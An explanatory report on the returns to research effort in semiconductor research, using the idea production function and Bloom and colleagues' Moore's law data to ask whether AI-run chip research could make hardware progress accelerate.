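# Returns to Research Effort in Semiconductors and the Hardware Feedback Loop

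## How chips improve and why AI might speed it up

Semiconductor research covers the design of computer chips and the development of the processes, machines and materials used to make them. For more than half a century it has made chips exponentially better for the money, while requiring steeply rising staff and spending. The returns to research effort are the amount of chip progress that a given increase in research produces. They matter for artificial intelligence (AI) because AI runs on chips. If AI systems come to do much of the chip research, better chips would make it possible to run more of these systems, which could then improve chips further. Whether this hardware feedback loop would make progress accelerate depends largely on the returns to research effort.

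### Transistors, fabs and nodes

A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon carrying transistors and the metal wires that connect them. A transistor is an electrical switch. Current runs between two electrodes, the source and the drain, and a third part between them, the gate, turns the current on or off. Enough switches wired together can do logic and arithmetic. The journalist Samuel Moore estimates in *The Node Is Nonsense* that since Intel's 4004 processor of 1971, transistors have shrunk about a thousandfold in linear dimensions, and the number on a single chip has grown about 15-million-fold.

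Factories called fabs make chips by building circuits in layers on a blank disc of silicon, called a wafer. *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021) describes how a fab makes one layer. A machine deposits a film of material, which then gets a light-sensitive coating. A lithography machine shines light through a patterned plate onto the coating, and an etching tool carves the resulting pattern into the film below. Polishing flattens the surface, and the cycle repeats, for dozens of layers in some chips. Lithography largely determines how small the features can be, and the most advanced lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light.

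Chip manufacturing is slow and expensive. The US Semiconductor Industry Association's *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (2021) counts 400 to 1,400 steps, which take about 12 weeks on average and up to 20 for advanced processes. One EUV machine can cost $150 million, and a fab for advanced logic or memory chips costs about $20 billion. Fabs that run the newest manufacturing process in commercial use are called leading-edge, and by 2020 only Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC were still pursuing the next processes for logic chips.

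Each generation of chip manufacturing technology is called a process node and has a name in nanometres (billionths of a metre). Through the 1970s and 1980s, the number matched both the length of a transistor's gate and half the spacing between neighbouring wires. Each new node made these features about 30% smaller, and because 0.7 times 0.7 is roughly one half, twice as many transistors fitted into the same area. The two dimensions later diverged, and the name no longer gave the gate length. Transistors of the "130 nm" node had 70 nm gates, and Intel's "22 nm" transistors of 2011 had 26 nm gates. Names are also not comparable between firms. *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap*, in the trade magazine All About Industries, equates the density of Intel's "10 nm" node with that of TSMC's and Samsung's "7 nm" nodes. Node names therefore can't be used to calculate a rate of progress.

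### What Moore's law claims

Gordon Moore, then head of research at the early chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, argued in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) that putting more components on a chip makes each one cheaper. The cost of the silicon and the package is spread over more of them. Past some point, though, a more complicated chip is so likely to contain a defect that the cost per component rises again. At any given time, therefore, a certain number of components per chip minimizes the cost per component. In 1965 that number was about 50. Moore observed that it had been doubling roughly every year and saw no reason for this to stop for at least ten years, which would bring it to 65,000 by 1975. He had little evidence for this trend, which the Computer History Museum's *1965* describes as a line through five points, from 1959 to 1964. People now usually state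 the law as a doubling of a logic chip's transistor count every one and a half to two years.

Moore's law describes how many components fit economically on a chip, not how fast the chip runs. WikiChip, a reference site on chips, notes that people often read it as a claim about performance and clock frequency, in part because the two went together for decades. Moore remarked that smaller circuits can run faster for the same power per unit of area, a regularity that engineers later called Dennard scaling. In the early 2000s, processors reached the limit of how much heat they could shed, and shrinking their components no longer automatically made them faster. NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Review* (2026) says that Moore's law has slowed and Dennard scaling has ended, but the company has an interest in that diagnosis because it sells AI processors as the alternative to general-purpose ones.

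Moore's law is a trend that depends on research and engineering effort, not a law of nature. Moore saw no fundamental obstacle to raising the share of working chips that a fab could get from each wafer, writing, "Only the engineering effort is needed." He did not estimate how much effort the trend as a whole would need, but the research effort behind it rose about eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

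### Where the improvement comes from

Smaller transistors are one of several sources of better chips, and perhaps no longer the main one for AI chips. *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, by Nvidia's chief scientist Bill Dally (2024), divides the improvement in Nvidia's processors into five factors. Between a 2012 Nvidia processor and the 2024 B200, the top speed of a single processor at running trained AI models rose about 5,000-fold, from roughly 4 trillion operations per second to 20,000 trillion. The five factors multiply to about that figure.

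- **Lower-precision arithmetic, 32-fold.** The older chip handled numbers 32 bits long, the newer one numbers of 4 bits. Short numbers need smaller circuits and less movement of data, and neural networks tolerate the rounding surprisingly well.
- **More complex instructions, 12.5-fold.** Fetching and decoding an instruction costs energy whatever the instruction does: about 30 picojoules in Dally's example, against 1.5 for the multiplication and addition that follow. An instruction that multiplies whole blocks of numbers does some 160 picojoules of useful work for the same overhead.
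- **Manufacturing process, about threefold,** from the 28 nm node to the 4 nm node.
- **Sparsity, twofold.** The chip skips multiplications by zero when a model has enough zeros in the right places.
- **Size, twofold.** The B200 consists of two pieces of silicon, each as large as a lithography machine can print.

Dally had made the same point a year earlier about a shorter period. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Outlines Jensen 'Huang's Law' of Computing* reported that the move from 28 nm to 5 nm accounted for a factor of only 2.5 in a thousandfold gain.

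These are a company's figures for its own products, so they should be discounted somewhat. They compare 4-bit operations with 32-bit ones, which do more work. They also leave out prices, and doubling the silicon hardly improves what a given sum of money buys. The threefold gain credited to manufacturing looks low too, because denser transistors made room for the circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers. Even after a generous correction, design still accounts for a large part of the gain. Some of that gain cannot be repeated, because the length of a 4-bit number can be halved only twice more, to a single bit.

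The rest of the improvement comes from memory and packaging. A computer's working memory is DRAM, which stores each bit as a charge in a tiny capacitor behind one transistor. DRAM normally sits on separate chips from the processor, and in 2020 Samuel Moore already described the link between memory and logic as a major bottleneck. A processor that is waiting for data gains little from faster arithmetic. Packaging used to mean cutting up the wafer and putting each chip in a protective case, but it now also includes stacking chips or mounting several close together on a shared base. For AI, the most important product of this work is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of DRAM chips beside the processor. The B200 has 192 gigabytes of HBM and can move 8 terabytes a second in and out of it. Its two pieces of silicon exchange data at 10 terabytes a second and behave as one processor.

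### Who does the research

In the industry's early decades, one company would design, make and package a chip. Intel and Samsung still combine design and manufacturing, but elsewhere the work is split between companies. Nvidia designs chips but owns no fabs, while TSMC makes chips to other firms' designs. The Dutch company ASML builds EUV machines. Designers depend on specialised software because nobody can lay out billions of transistors by hand. Three suppliers (Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens's Mentor) held about 70% of that software market in 2021, according to *Mapping the Semiconductor Supply Chain* by the Washington think tank CSIS. Other companies supply the fabs with wafers, gases and light-sensitive coatings.

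The Semiconductor Industry Association divides the industry's research and development spending of 2019, about $92 billion, as follows.

| Activity | Examples | Share of research spending |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, the design teams at Intel | 53% |
| Pre-competitive research | Universities, public laboratories, joint projects | 15–20% |
| Wafer fabrication | TSMC, the fabs of Samsung and Intel | 13% |
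| Manufacturing equipment | ASML | 9% |
| Design software and reusable circuit blocks | Synopsys, Cadence | 3% |
| Assembly, packaging and testing | Amkor | 3% |
| Materials | Makers of wafers and chemicals | 1% |

The figure for pre-competitive research, the open scientific work that comes before any product, is the least reliable. The association had no data for semiconductors, so it used the usual share of basic research in national economies. The table also predates the AI boom. NVIDIA's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026) shows that the company spent $6.3 billion on research and development in the three months to April 2026, up from $4.0 billion a year earlier. The $6.3 billion is more than 25% of what the entire industry spent in an average three months of 2019, without adjusting for inflation.

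Design has become expensive for ordinary firms too. In a leaflet on tax credits for chip design, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2023) puts the cost of designing a chip at $29 million for the 65 nm node in 2006 and $872 million for the 3 nm node in 2023. The association is lobbying for a subsidy, so it has reason to pick striking examples, and the later chip is far more capable. But the thirtyfold rise is consistent with other reports from people in the industry that the work is getting harder.

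The work is also spread across countries. *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues, 2024) finds that American companies lead in design and design software, American, European and Japanese companies share the lead in equipment, and Taiwanese and South Korean companies lead in advanced manufacturing. An AI developer that wanted to automate chip research would need cooperation from firms on three continents, and most of these firms guard their methods closely.

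### The feedback loop

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes a "chip technology feedback loop", in which AI systems take over the thinking and design work in the research departments of firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Their work improves chips, so each dollar of hardware does more computing. The same money can then run more copies of an AI system, or a larger and more capable one. This extra AI labour goes into chip research and improves chips again.

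In a separate software loop, AI systems improve the algorithms and training methods of their successors without needing new chips. In another loop, AI and robots build more chip factories, which increases the number of chips whether or not the chips themselves improve.

The feedback loop through chip technology runs at different speeds depending on what is being improved. A fab can often start printing a new design within weeks, though it takes many months to print enough of the new chips to matter. An improved lithography machine must be built and installed before it can print anything. Basic science takes even longer. The Semiconductor Industry Association estimates 10 to 15 years from the first research paper on a technique to mass production, and EUV lithography took almost four decades. This suggests that AI would affect design first, which would help the loop because more than half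 of research spending goes to design. But progress in design has come partly from one-off gains, such as using numbers with fewer bits. If those gains run low, progress would depend more on the slower parts of the industry.

Davidson and colleagues think the slow parts need not set the loop's pace. They argue that AI would shorten the delays as it improved, and that basic materials science drives only a small part of progress. They offer no measurement for the second claim, and the history of EUV is some evidence against it, because chips at 7 nm and below came to rely on decades-old research. They accept that chip research will probably be harder to automate than AI software research. Much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice inside companies that do not build AI, and the experiments happen in the physical world.

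Suppose AI systems can nonetheless do the work. In the past, companies had to hire and train chip researchers, so research effort grew only as fast as budgets and universities allowed, even as chips improved. With AI researchers, better chips would also increase the supply of researchers, because doubling the computing per dollar would let the same budget run about twice as many of them. But each further improvement is also harder to find than the last. With twice as many researchers, the next doubling in chip quality would take less time than the previous one if it required less than twice as much research, and more time if it required more than twice as much.

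## Growth theory: when better chips lead to ever faster progress

Economists use a formula called the idea production function to weigh a growing supply of researchers against the growing difficulty of research. *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones 1995) introduced the version that several recent models of AI-driven research use. Jones wanted to explain growth in whole economies, but economists have since applied his function to single technologies, including computer hardware.

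### The idea production function

The function is:

dA/dt = δ × S^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of chip technology, such as the computing operations per second that a dollar of hardware buys, and dA/dt is how fast A rises. S is research effort, measured as the effective number of researchers. δ (delta) is a constant that sets the overall pace but does not affect whether progress accelerates.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes parallel research. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.75, they make it only about 1.7 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes diminishing returns, which are easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

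growth rate of A = δ × S^λ × A^(−β)

With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−β). The growth rate therefore falls by 13% per doubling if β is 0.2 and by 58% if β is 1.25.

In the model that Jones set out to correct, β was 0 and λ was 1, so a fixed number of researchers could sustain exponential growth forever, and twice as many would double the growth rate. Jones argued that the record of industrialised economies contradicts this. Bloom, Jones and colleagues later calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017) that research effort in the United States had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth had been roughly stable or fallen. With β above zero, steady growth needs an ever-growing number of researchers. In Jones's model, long-run growth therefore depends on population growth.

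### What growth rates reveal about returns

Suppose that chip technology grows at a constant rate. Then S^λ must be rising exactly as fast as A^β, since otherwise the growth rate would change. This means that λ times the growth rate of S equals β times the growth rate of A, or:

r = λ/β = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of S

The returns parameter, r, can be estimated by dividing the growth rate of chip technology by the growth rate of research effort. If chip technology grows by 30% a year while research effort grows by 6%, r is 5. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) calls this the naive method and recommends it only for rough estimates. The method is exact when both technology and research effort grow exponentially. Otherwise it works fairly well if research effort keeps rising and λ is large, but it can mislead when λ is small.

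The two growth rates don't determine λ and β separately. An r of 5 is equally consistent with a λ of 1 and a β of 0.2, or a λ of 0.4 and a β of 0.08. The function has three unknowns (δ, λ and β), so estimating them separately requires measurements of the technology on at least four dates, along with the research effort between those dates. Noisy data requires more measurements. Erdil and colleagues report that often no measure of research effort fits the data significantly better than setting λ to zero, which would mean that research effort has no effect.

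Modellers therefore tend to assume a value for λ and work out β from the ratio. For software, *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, assumes a λ of 0.4 and takes a ratio of 1.25 from Erdil and colleagues, which gives a β of 0.32.

The returns parameter also describes what happens when cumulative research doubles. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) defines it this way because today's technology rests on all the research done so far. If chip firms doubled their research staff overnight, chips would start to improve faster, but they would not be better the next morning. By this measure, 200 people working for a year do twice as much research as 100 people.

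Solving the function shows why the two descriptions agree. When λ is 1, each unit of research adds the same amount to A^β. Once technology is far above its starting level, A is therefore proportional to cumulative research raised to the power 1/β. Doubling cumulative research then doubles A about 1/β times, or five times if β is 0.2. Under steady exponential growth, current and cumulative research grow at the same percentage rate, so using either one in the ratio gives the same result.

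The distinction matters when research effort jumps, as it might if AI systems took over the work. With λ below 1, progress also depends on how the research is spread over time. At a λ of 0.75, 200 researchers working for one year achieve 16% less than 100 researchers working for two years.

### Closing the loop

Now suppose that AI systems do all chip research on a fixed budget. Since that budget runs twice as many AI researchers each time chip technology doubles, S is proportional to A. Substituting this into the growth equation gives:

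growth rate of A = k × A^(λ−β)

where k is another constant. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as chips improve, and progress accelerates. If the two are equal, chips improve at a constant exponential rate. If λ is smaller, progress slows down. Since r is λ/β, the self-acceleration threshold is an r of 1. Only the ratio matters for crossing it, which is fortunate, because the ratio is the part that the data can show.

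How fast progress accelerates depends on λ and β separately. If r is 5, each doubling takes 57% as long as the one before when λ is 1, and 80% as long when λ is 0.4.

The step from better chips to more researchers assumes that quantity can make up for quality. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that such models imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, a leading researcher in the field. The objection probably applies to chip research too, since a million copies of a mediocre AI engineer might never invent a new kind of transistor. The equation also leaves out the benefit of running larger and more capable AI systems. The first problem leads it to overestimate progress and the second to underestimate it, and the equation doesn't show which effect is larger.

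The letter r means different things in different papers. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, uses r for 1+λ−β, the exponent on A in the equation for dA/dt once the loop is closed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, uses γ for that exponent and r for λ/β. Both quantities have a threshold of 1, so either can be used to tell whether progress accelerates, but their values can differ. With λ at 1 and β at 0.2, λ/β is 5 and the exponent is 1.8. A reader who mistook 1.8 for the ratio would think that returns were much closer to the threshold than they are.

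*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the relevant elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%, is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. This elasticity describes research with a constant number of researchers, where the exponent is 1−β, so treating it as evidence against the feedback loop would be a similar confusion. Closing the loop adds λ to the exponent. In an industry with a β of 0.2 and a λ of 1, the exponent rises from 0.8 to 1.8.

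### Three worked cases

Three cases show the effect of the threshold. In each, λ is 1 and the first doubling of chip technology takes two years. Each later doubling needs 2^β times as much research as the one before, so with a constant number of researchers it takes 2^β times as long. With the loop closed, the number of researchers also doubles each time, so each doubling takes 2^(β−1) times as long as the one before.

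| | β = 0.2, constant researchers | β = 0.2, loop closed | β = 1.25, loop closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns parameter r | 5 | 5 | 0.8 |
| Length of each doubling relative to the one before | 1.15 | 0.57 | 1.19 |
| First doubling | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| Second doubling | 2.3 years | 1.1 years | 2.4 years |
| Fifth doubling | 3.5 years | 11 weeks | 4 years |
| Tenth doubling | 7 years | 5 days | 9.5 years |
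| Total for ten doublings | 40 years | 4.7 years | 49 years |

High returns alone do not produce acceleration. With a β of 0.2 and a constant number of researchers, each doubling takes slightly longer than the last. The same β produces runaway progress once better chips increase the number of researchers. Successive doublings then take 2 years, 1.15 years, 0.66 years and so on, and the total never exceeds about 4.7 years, however many doublings follow.

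With a β of 1.25, progress does not accelerate in the closed loop, but later doublings take much less time than they would without it. If the number of researchers stayed constant, each doubling would take 2.4 times as long as the one before, and the tenth would take almost 4,900 years. With the loop, the tenth would take less than ten years.

A loop below the threshold also magnifies the effect of spending. At an r of 0.8, human research effort that grows by 5% a year sustains chip progress of 4% a year. If better chips also add AI researchers, who then improve chips further, a research budget that grows by 5% a year sustains chip progress of about 20% a year. The loop multiplies growth by 1/(1−r), which becomes very large as r approaches 1. Chip progress could therefore be much faster than at any time in the industry's history, even with r well below the threshold for self-acceleration.

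The chip loop also does not have to reach the threshold alone. According to Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, the returns parameters of separate loops add up, so a chip loop at 0.8 and a software loop at 0.5 would together produce acceleration. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds a loop through the economy, in which higher output pays for more research. In its model, growth becomes explosive when the combined strength of the technological and economic loops outweighs diminishing returns.

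### Why falling research productivity allows acceleration

Research productivity is the growth rate of a technology divided by the research effort behind it. With λ at 1, it is proportional to A^(−β), so whenever β is above zero it falls as technology improves, even if progress is accelerating. With β at 0.2, for example, research productivity falls to a quarter of its starting value after ten doublings of the technology. But the closed loop has by then increased the number of researchers 1,024-fold, so chips improve 256 times as fast.

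Research effort on chips rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, enough to offset the added difficulty of about 21 doublings in the number of transistors on a chip. If the number of researchers had doubled every time the transistor count did, it would have risen eighteenfold after little more than four doublings. The industry would have had far more researchers than it needed to keep up the pace, and progress would have sped up.

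The yearly fall in research productivity is a poor measure of diminishing returns. When λ is 1, it equals β multiplied by the technology's growth rate, so productivity can fall quickly in a fast-moving industry even if β is small. Bloom and colleagues estimate β at about 0.2 for semiconductors and above 3 for the US economy as a whole, although research productivity fell by about 7% a year in semiconductors and 5% a year in the economy. The feedback loop depends on β, which determines how much research productivity falls each time the level of technology doubles.

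### When part of the research is physical

Chip research also needs test wafers, tools and pilot lines, and a faster processor does not directly provide more of them. The simplest way to account for this is to treat research input as a weighted product:

S = C^c × P^(1−c)

C is thinking and design work, P is the physical input, and c is the cognitive share, between 0 and 1. If AI does all the thinking and the physical input stays fixed, doubling chip technology doubles C but multiplies S by only 2^c. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(cλ−β), and progress accelerates only when c × r is above 1.

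In this setup, a cognitive share below 1 scales down the returns parameter. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill start from an r of about 5 for all inputs to hardware research, assume a cognitive share of 60%, and get an r of about 3. In the worked case with a β of 0.2, the same share would make each doubling take 76% as long as the one before, instead of 57%, and the total time would converge to 8.3 years instead of 4.7. Progress accelerates if the cognitive share is above 20% with an r of 5, or above 67% with an r of 1.5.

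This is an optimistic way to model physical experiments, because in a weighted product, doubling the amount of thinking always raises research input by the same percentage, even when there are hardly any test wafers to study. If experiments were a strict bottleneck, so that progress could go no faster than they did, the acceleration would stop no matter how high r was. The cognitive share, c, can at least be measured in principle, because it equals the share of research spending that goes to thinking and design if companies buy the cheapest mix of inputs.

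### Why the infinite end point is not a forecast

In the accelerating case, if all the doublings together take less than five years, however many there are, chip technology becomes infinitely good within five years. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a version of it in 1985, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* retells. If AI researchers kept doubling computing speeds, and each doubling made the researchers twice as fast, the doublings would take two years, one year, half a year and so on, and the series would end after four years. Solomonoff's example has no diminishing returns. With diminishing returns, the series would end later, after 4.7 years if β is 0.2 and after about 30 years if β is 0.9.

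*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* compares these end points to singularities in physics, which often indicate where a model must stop working. In the case above, that point is fairly clearly the fifth doubling, which would take 11 weeks, because making a chip takes about 12 weeks on average. The equation includes no delay between an improvement and its use. A real loop has such a delay, called the generation time, and it would have to shrink towards zero for growth to reach infinity at a finite date. If the generation time has a lower limit, growth can still accelerate for a while, but it can't reach that end point.

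Progress would also slow as a technology approached its physical limits, because further improvements would become much harder to find and r would drop below 1. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill therefore describe accelerating growth as one part of an S-curve. The model can be useful for that part even if it fails near the limits. Four doublings, which would take a little over four years in the accelerating case, would already make chips 16 times better.

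### What a power law assumes

The idea production function contains two power laws, which are relationships in which doubling one quantity always multiplies another by the same factor. No economic theory proves that either is right. The first implies that each doubling of chip technology reduces research productivity by the same fraction, whether it is the third doubling or the fortieth. The second implies that each doubling of research effort speeds up progress by the same factor, however many researchers there already are.

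Cunningham and colleagues allow the exponents to vary. In their framework, acceleration at one level of technology doesn't imply acceleration at the next, and a technology can go through a growth spurt that later ends. This flexibility makes past data less useful for predicting the future. An r of 5 over the past fifty years would show only that returns were high for the technologies the industry has already passed through.

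A variant in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the growth rate proportional to the logarithm of research effort and leaves out diminishing returns. If better chips add to research effort, progress under this function always accelerates, but gradually. Starting from the equivalent of 1,000 researchers, the second doubling would take about 9% less time than the first, and progress would not become infinite in a finite time. The logarithmic function fits the history of chips less well, because it implies that an eighteenfold rise in research effort should have made chips improve faster, and it did not.

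The assumption about parallel research is more worrying for a feedback loop. Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 partly because they measure research effort as spending divided by wages, which already gives less weight to less talented, lower-paid researchers. They also tried a λ of 0.75 and still found research productivity falling in nearly every case. But they note that λ could be lower in the short run, since a company that doubles its research within a year will waste more of it than one that grows slowly. AI researchers could multiply much faster than human ones. Research effort grew eighteenfold over the 43 years of the historical record, but in the accelerating case it grows a thousandfold in less than five years.

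In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that the standard function breaks down under such conditions because it implies that enough researchers could make a technology advance arbitrarily fast. In his example, no number of today's engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they would have to find, make and test improvements in sequence. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, would let more people work usefully at once. He calls these tools parallelization technology and treats their rate of improvement as a separate quantity that economists have barely studied.

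If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual threshold still holds. If it lags somewhat behind, progress still explodes, but later. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely. Trammell's argument concerns AI research, but chip research is at least as hard to parallelize because test wafers take weeks to process. In his model, a historical growth ratio below 1 would rule out self-acceleration on fixed inputs, but a ratio above 1 would not establish it.

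## The industry record: research effort and Moore's law since 1971

The estimate of β at about 0.2 for semiconductors comes from a short case study in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which Bloom and colleagues wrote to settle an argument about economic growth. Jones had pointed out in 1995 that economies kept adding researchers without growing faster. Some economists replied that a larger economy also makes more kinds of products, so total research could rise while the research on each product stayed the same. They argued that this constant research could keep each product improving by the same percentage every year. Bloom and colleagues tested the claim on individual products. Chips looked like a favourable case for it because few products have improved so fast for so long.

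### How the study measured effort and progress

To measure research effort, Bloom and colleagues added up the yearly research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers worldwide. For conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba, they used patent records to estimate how much of the research concerned semiconductors. They divided each year's total by the average income that year of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. In their income series, which the blog Nintil reproduces, that average was $48,450 in 1995 and $92,898 in 2015. A research budget of $1 billion therefore counts as about 20,600 researchers in 1995 and 10,800 in 2015. Some of the money paid for equipment and materials, so the figure is the number of people the budget could have hired.

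Dividing by consumer prices instead would have biased the result. Wages rise faster than prices in a growing economy, so the budget of a laboratory that employs the same 100 people every year rises even after inflation. The laboratory's research productivity would appear to fall even though its research had not changed.

Using American incomes for Taiwanese and South Korean firms is harder to defend. A dollar buys more research where engineers earn less, so the method probably undercounts research in those countries. If their share of the industry's research grew, effort rose by more than the study found.

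Bloom and colleagues assumed, rather than estimated, that the number of transistors per processor had doubled every two years throughout. They based this on Wikipedia's chart of transistor counts, which shows roughly a straight line on a logarithmic scale. They express the growth as 35% a year, which is a continuously compounded rate equivalent to a 41% rise from one year to the next. They mention that they could have used a separate growth rate for each decade. Because they chose a constant rate, every change in chip research productivity that they report comes from the spending data.

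### Eighteen times the effort for the same pace

Research effort rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014 while the growth rate was constant by assumption, so growth per researcher fell by a factor of 18. This is a decline of 6.8% a year, which halves research productivity about every ten years. If productivity had stayed at its 1971 level, the extra researchers would have made the number of transistors double every six weeks by 2014.

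The main figures changed little before publication. An early draft, quoted in DeLong's *Must-Read* (2017), put the rise in effort at more than 25-fold. The September 2017 working paper lowered it to 18-fold, and Bloom and colleagues kept that figure in the 2020 American Economic Review version. A passage from the journal version, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Is It Getting Harder for Research to Boost Productivity* (2020), rounds the yearly fall to 7%.

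The same data give the returns parameter, r. Transistor density doubled every two years for 43 years, which is 21.5 doublings. Research effort rose eighteenfold, which is 4.2 doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of density, so r is about 5. This estimate is not very sensitive to the effort figure, because r depends on the number of times effort doubled. If effort had risen by the early draft's factor of 25, r would be 4.6.

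The choice of λ does not affect r. With λ at 0.75, Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity falls 5.1% a year, which lowers β to about 0.15 and leaves r at 5.

The assumption of constant growth matters more. Bloom and colleagues note that any recent slowdown in Moore's law would only strengthen their finding that research productivity has fallen, since each researcher would have achieved even less. But a slowdown would weaken the case for self-acceleration. If density had doubled every three years on average, the same effort would have produced only 14.3 doublings, and r would be 3.4. An average over 43 years can also hide part of a decline in returns. If returns were very high in the 1970s and much lower by 2014, the lower value would be the relevant one for AI.

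### Chips compared with crops and the whole economy

Measured by β, chips had the mildest diminishing returns of the main cases that Bloom and colleagues examined, although the American Economic Association told general readers in *A dearth of ideas* (2020) that creativity in the semiconductor industry seemed to be slowing down. The table gives Bloom and colleagues' working-paper estimates, with the r that each β implies if λ is 1.

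| Field | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | β | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −9.9% | 7.2 | 0.14 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | −7.3% | 6.3 | 0.16 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | −6.1% | 6.8 | 0.15 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | −3.4% | 2.5 | 0.4 |
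| Sales of listed US firms | Three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 |

Chips have a low β because their research productivity fell 7% a year while growth was 35% a year (7/35 = 0.2). In the US economy, research productivity fell 5% a year while productivity grew only about 1.5%. Research productivity fell at nearly the same yearly rate for soybeans as for chips, but soybean yields took decades to double once, while chips went through about 20 doublings in that time.

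Bloom and colleagues also explain why so much money went into chip research even though its productivity was falling quickly. Chips are useful in almost every industry, so demand for better ones grew fast enough to justify the expense. Research effort on chips therefore rose faster than research effort in the economy as a whole, which pushed research productivity down.

The estimates for the other fields are less certain than they look in the table. The crop rows count only research on seeds. Adding research on crop protection, such as pesticides, lowers β to about 4 for corn, soybeans and wheat, and makes it negative for cotton, where research productivity rose. The figure for the whole economy depends on total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Guzey, Rischel and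 colleagues, 2021) argues that this is a terrible measure of innovation. Total factor productivity in the United States fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on an Intel processor rose from 3,500 to 134,000. The objection is a good one, and averaging by decade does not answer it, because the fall lasted about a decade. It does not apply to the chip estimate, which relies on a physical count.

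β also depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose that A counted the transistors along one edge of a chip instead of over its whole area. It would have grown half as fast, β would be about 0.4 and r about 2.6, although the research was exactly the same. For the feedback loop, the right unit is the one that determines how many AI researchers a budget can run, which is computing per dollar rather than transistors per chip.

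### Is exponential growth the right benchmark?

The economist Brad DeLong finds it odd to treat exponential growth as the norm and anything less as a sign that ideas are getting harder to find. By his count, chips in 2017 were 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s. He is not surprised that going from 32 million to 64 million times the original density takes 25 times as many researchers as going from one to two did.

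Guzey and colleagues show that measured research productivity depends heavily on how an idea's contribution is defined. If each new idea raises the number of transistors on a chip by a fixed percentage, research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, productivity rose about 64,000-fold, because chips gained about 1.16 million times as many transistors a year at the end of the period as at the beginning, with 18 times as many researchers.

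Bloom and colleagues partly concede the point in their paper. They write that ideas have no obvious unit and that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" In a reply published with Guzey and colleagues' essay, they defend the benchmark, arguing that exponential growth underlies the long rise in living standards. They also ask whether anyone really believes that the number of equally good researchers working on Moore's law was the same in 1975 as in 2005.

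The dispute is mostly about the word "harder", and r is the same on either definition. In the same equation, with a β of 0.2 and a λ of 1, each doubling of density reduces the percentage improvement per researcher by 13% and raises the number of transistors added per researcher by 74%. Over about 20 doublings, the percentage improvement per researcher falls by a factor of roughly 18, while the number of transistors added per researcher rises by a factor of tens of thousands. The percentage definition is more convenient here because a feedback loop needs the number of AI researchers to grow faster than the effort required for steady exponential progress.

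### Errors in counting research

Bloom and colleagues worry most about missing early research, because leaving out firms that were active in 1971 and later disappeared would make them overstate the growth in effort. They tried to prevent this by including companies such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor. Intel, which dominated later decades, accounted for only 0.4% of their 1971 total. Some early research may still be missing. If the true figure for 1971 was twice theirs, effort would have risen ninefold instead of eighteenfold, and r would be almost 7.

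A related mismatch has the opposite effect. The returns parameter concerns cumulative research, while the study measures annual research. The two grew by the same factor only if research before 1971 totaled about 15 years' worth at the 1971 level. That seems high, because integrated circuits were then only about 12 years old and the industry had been much smaller. If the earlier total was half as large, cumulative research rose about 35-fold by 2014, and r would be 4.2. Counting earlier work on transistors would reduce the difference between annual and cumulative growth.

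Progress in chips also draws on optics, chemistry and other fields whose research the study does not count. Bloom and colleagues point out that such spillovers make chip researchers look more productive than they are, so spillovers could explain a decline in productivity only if they were larger in the 1970s than later. Bloom and colleagues know of no evidence that they were. Spillovers are a bigger problem for r. If outside fields supplied a third of the effective research input, their effort grew as fast as the chip industry's, and the inputs combine as a weighted product, then doubling only the chip industry's research would produce about 3.4 doublings of density instead of five. The lower figure would apply if AI automated research only at chip firms, but not if it automated research in every field.

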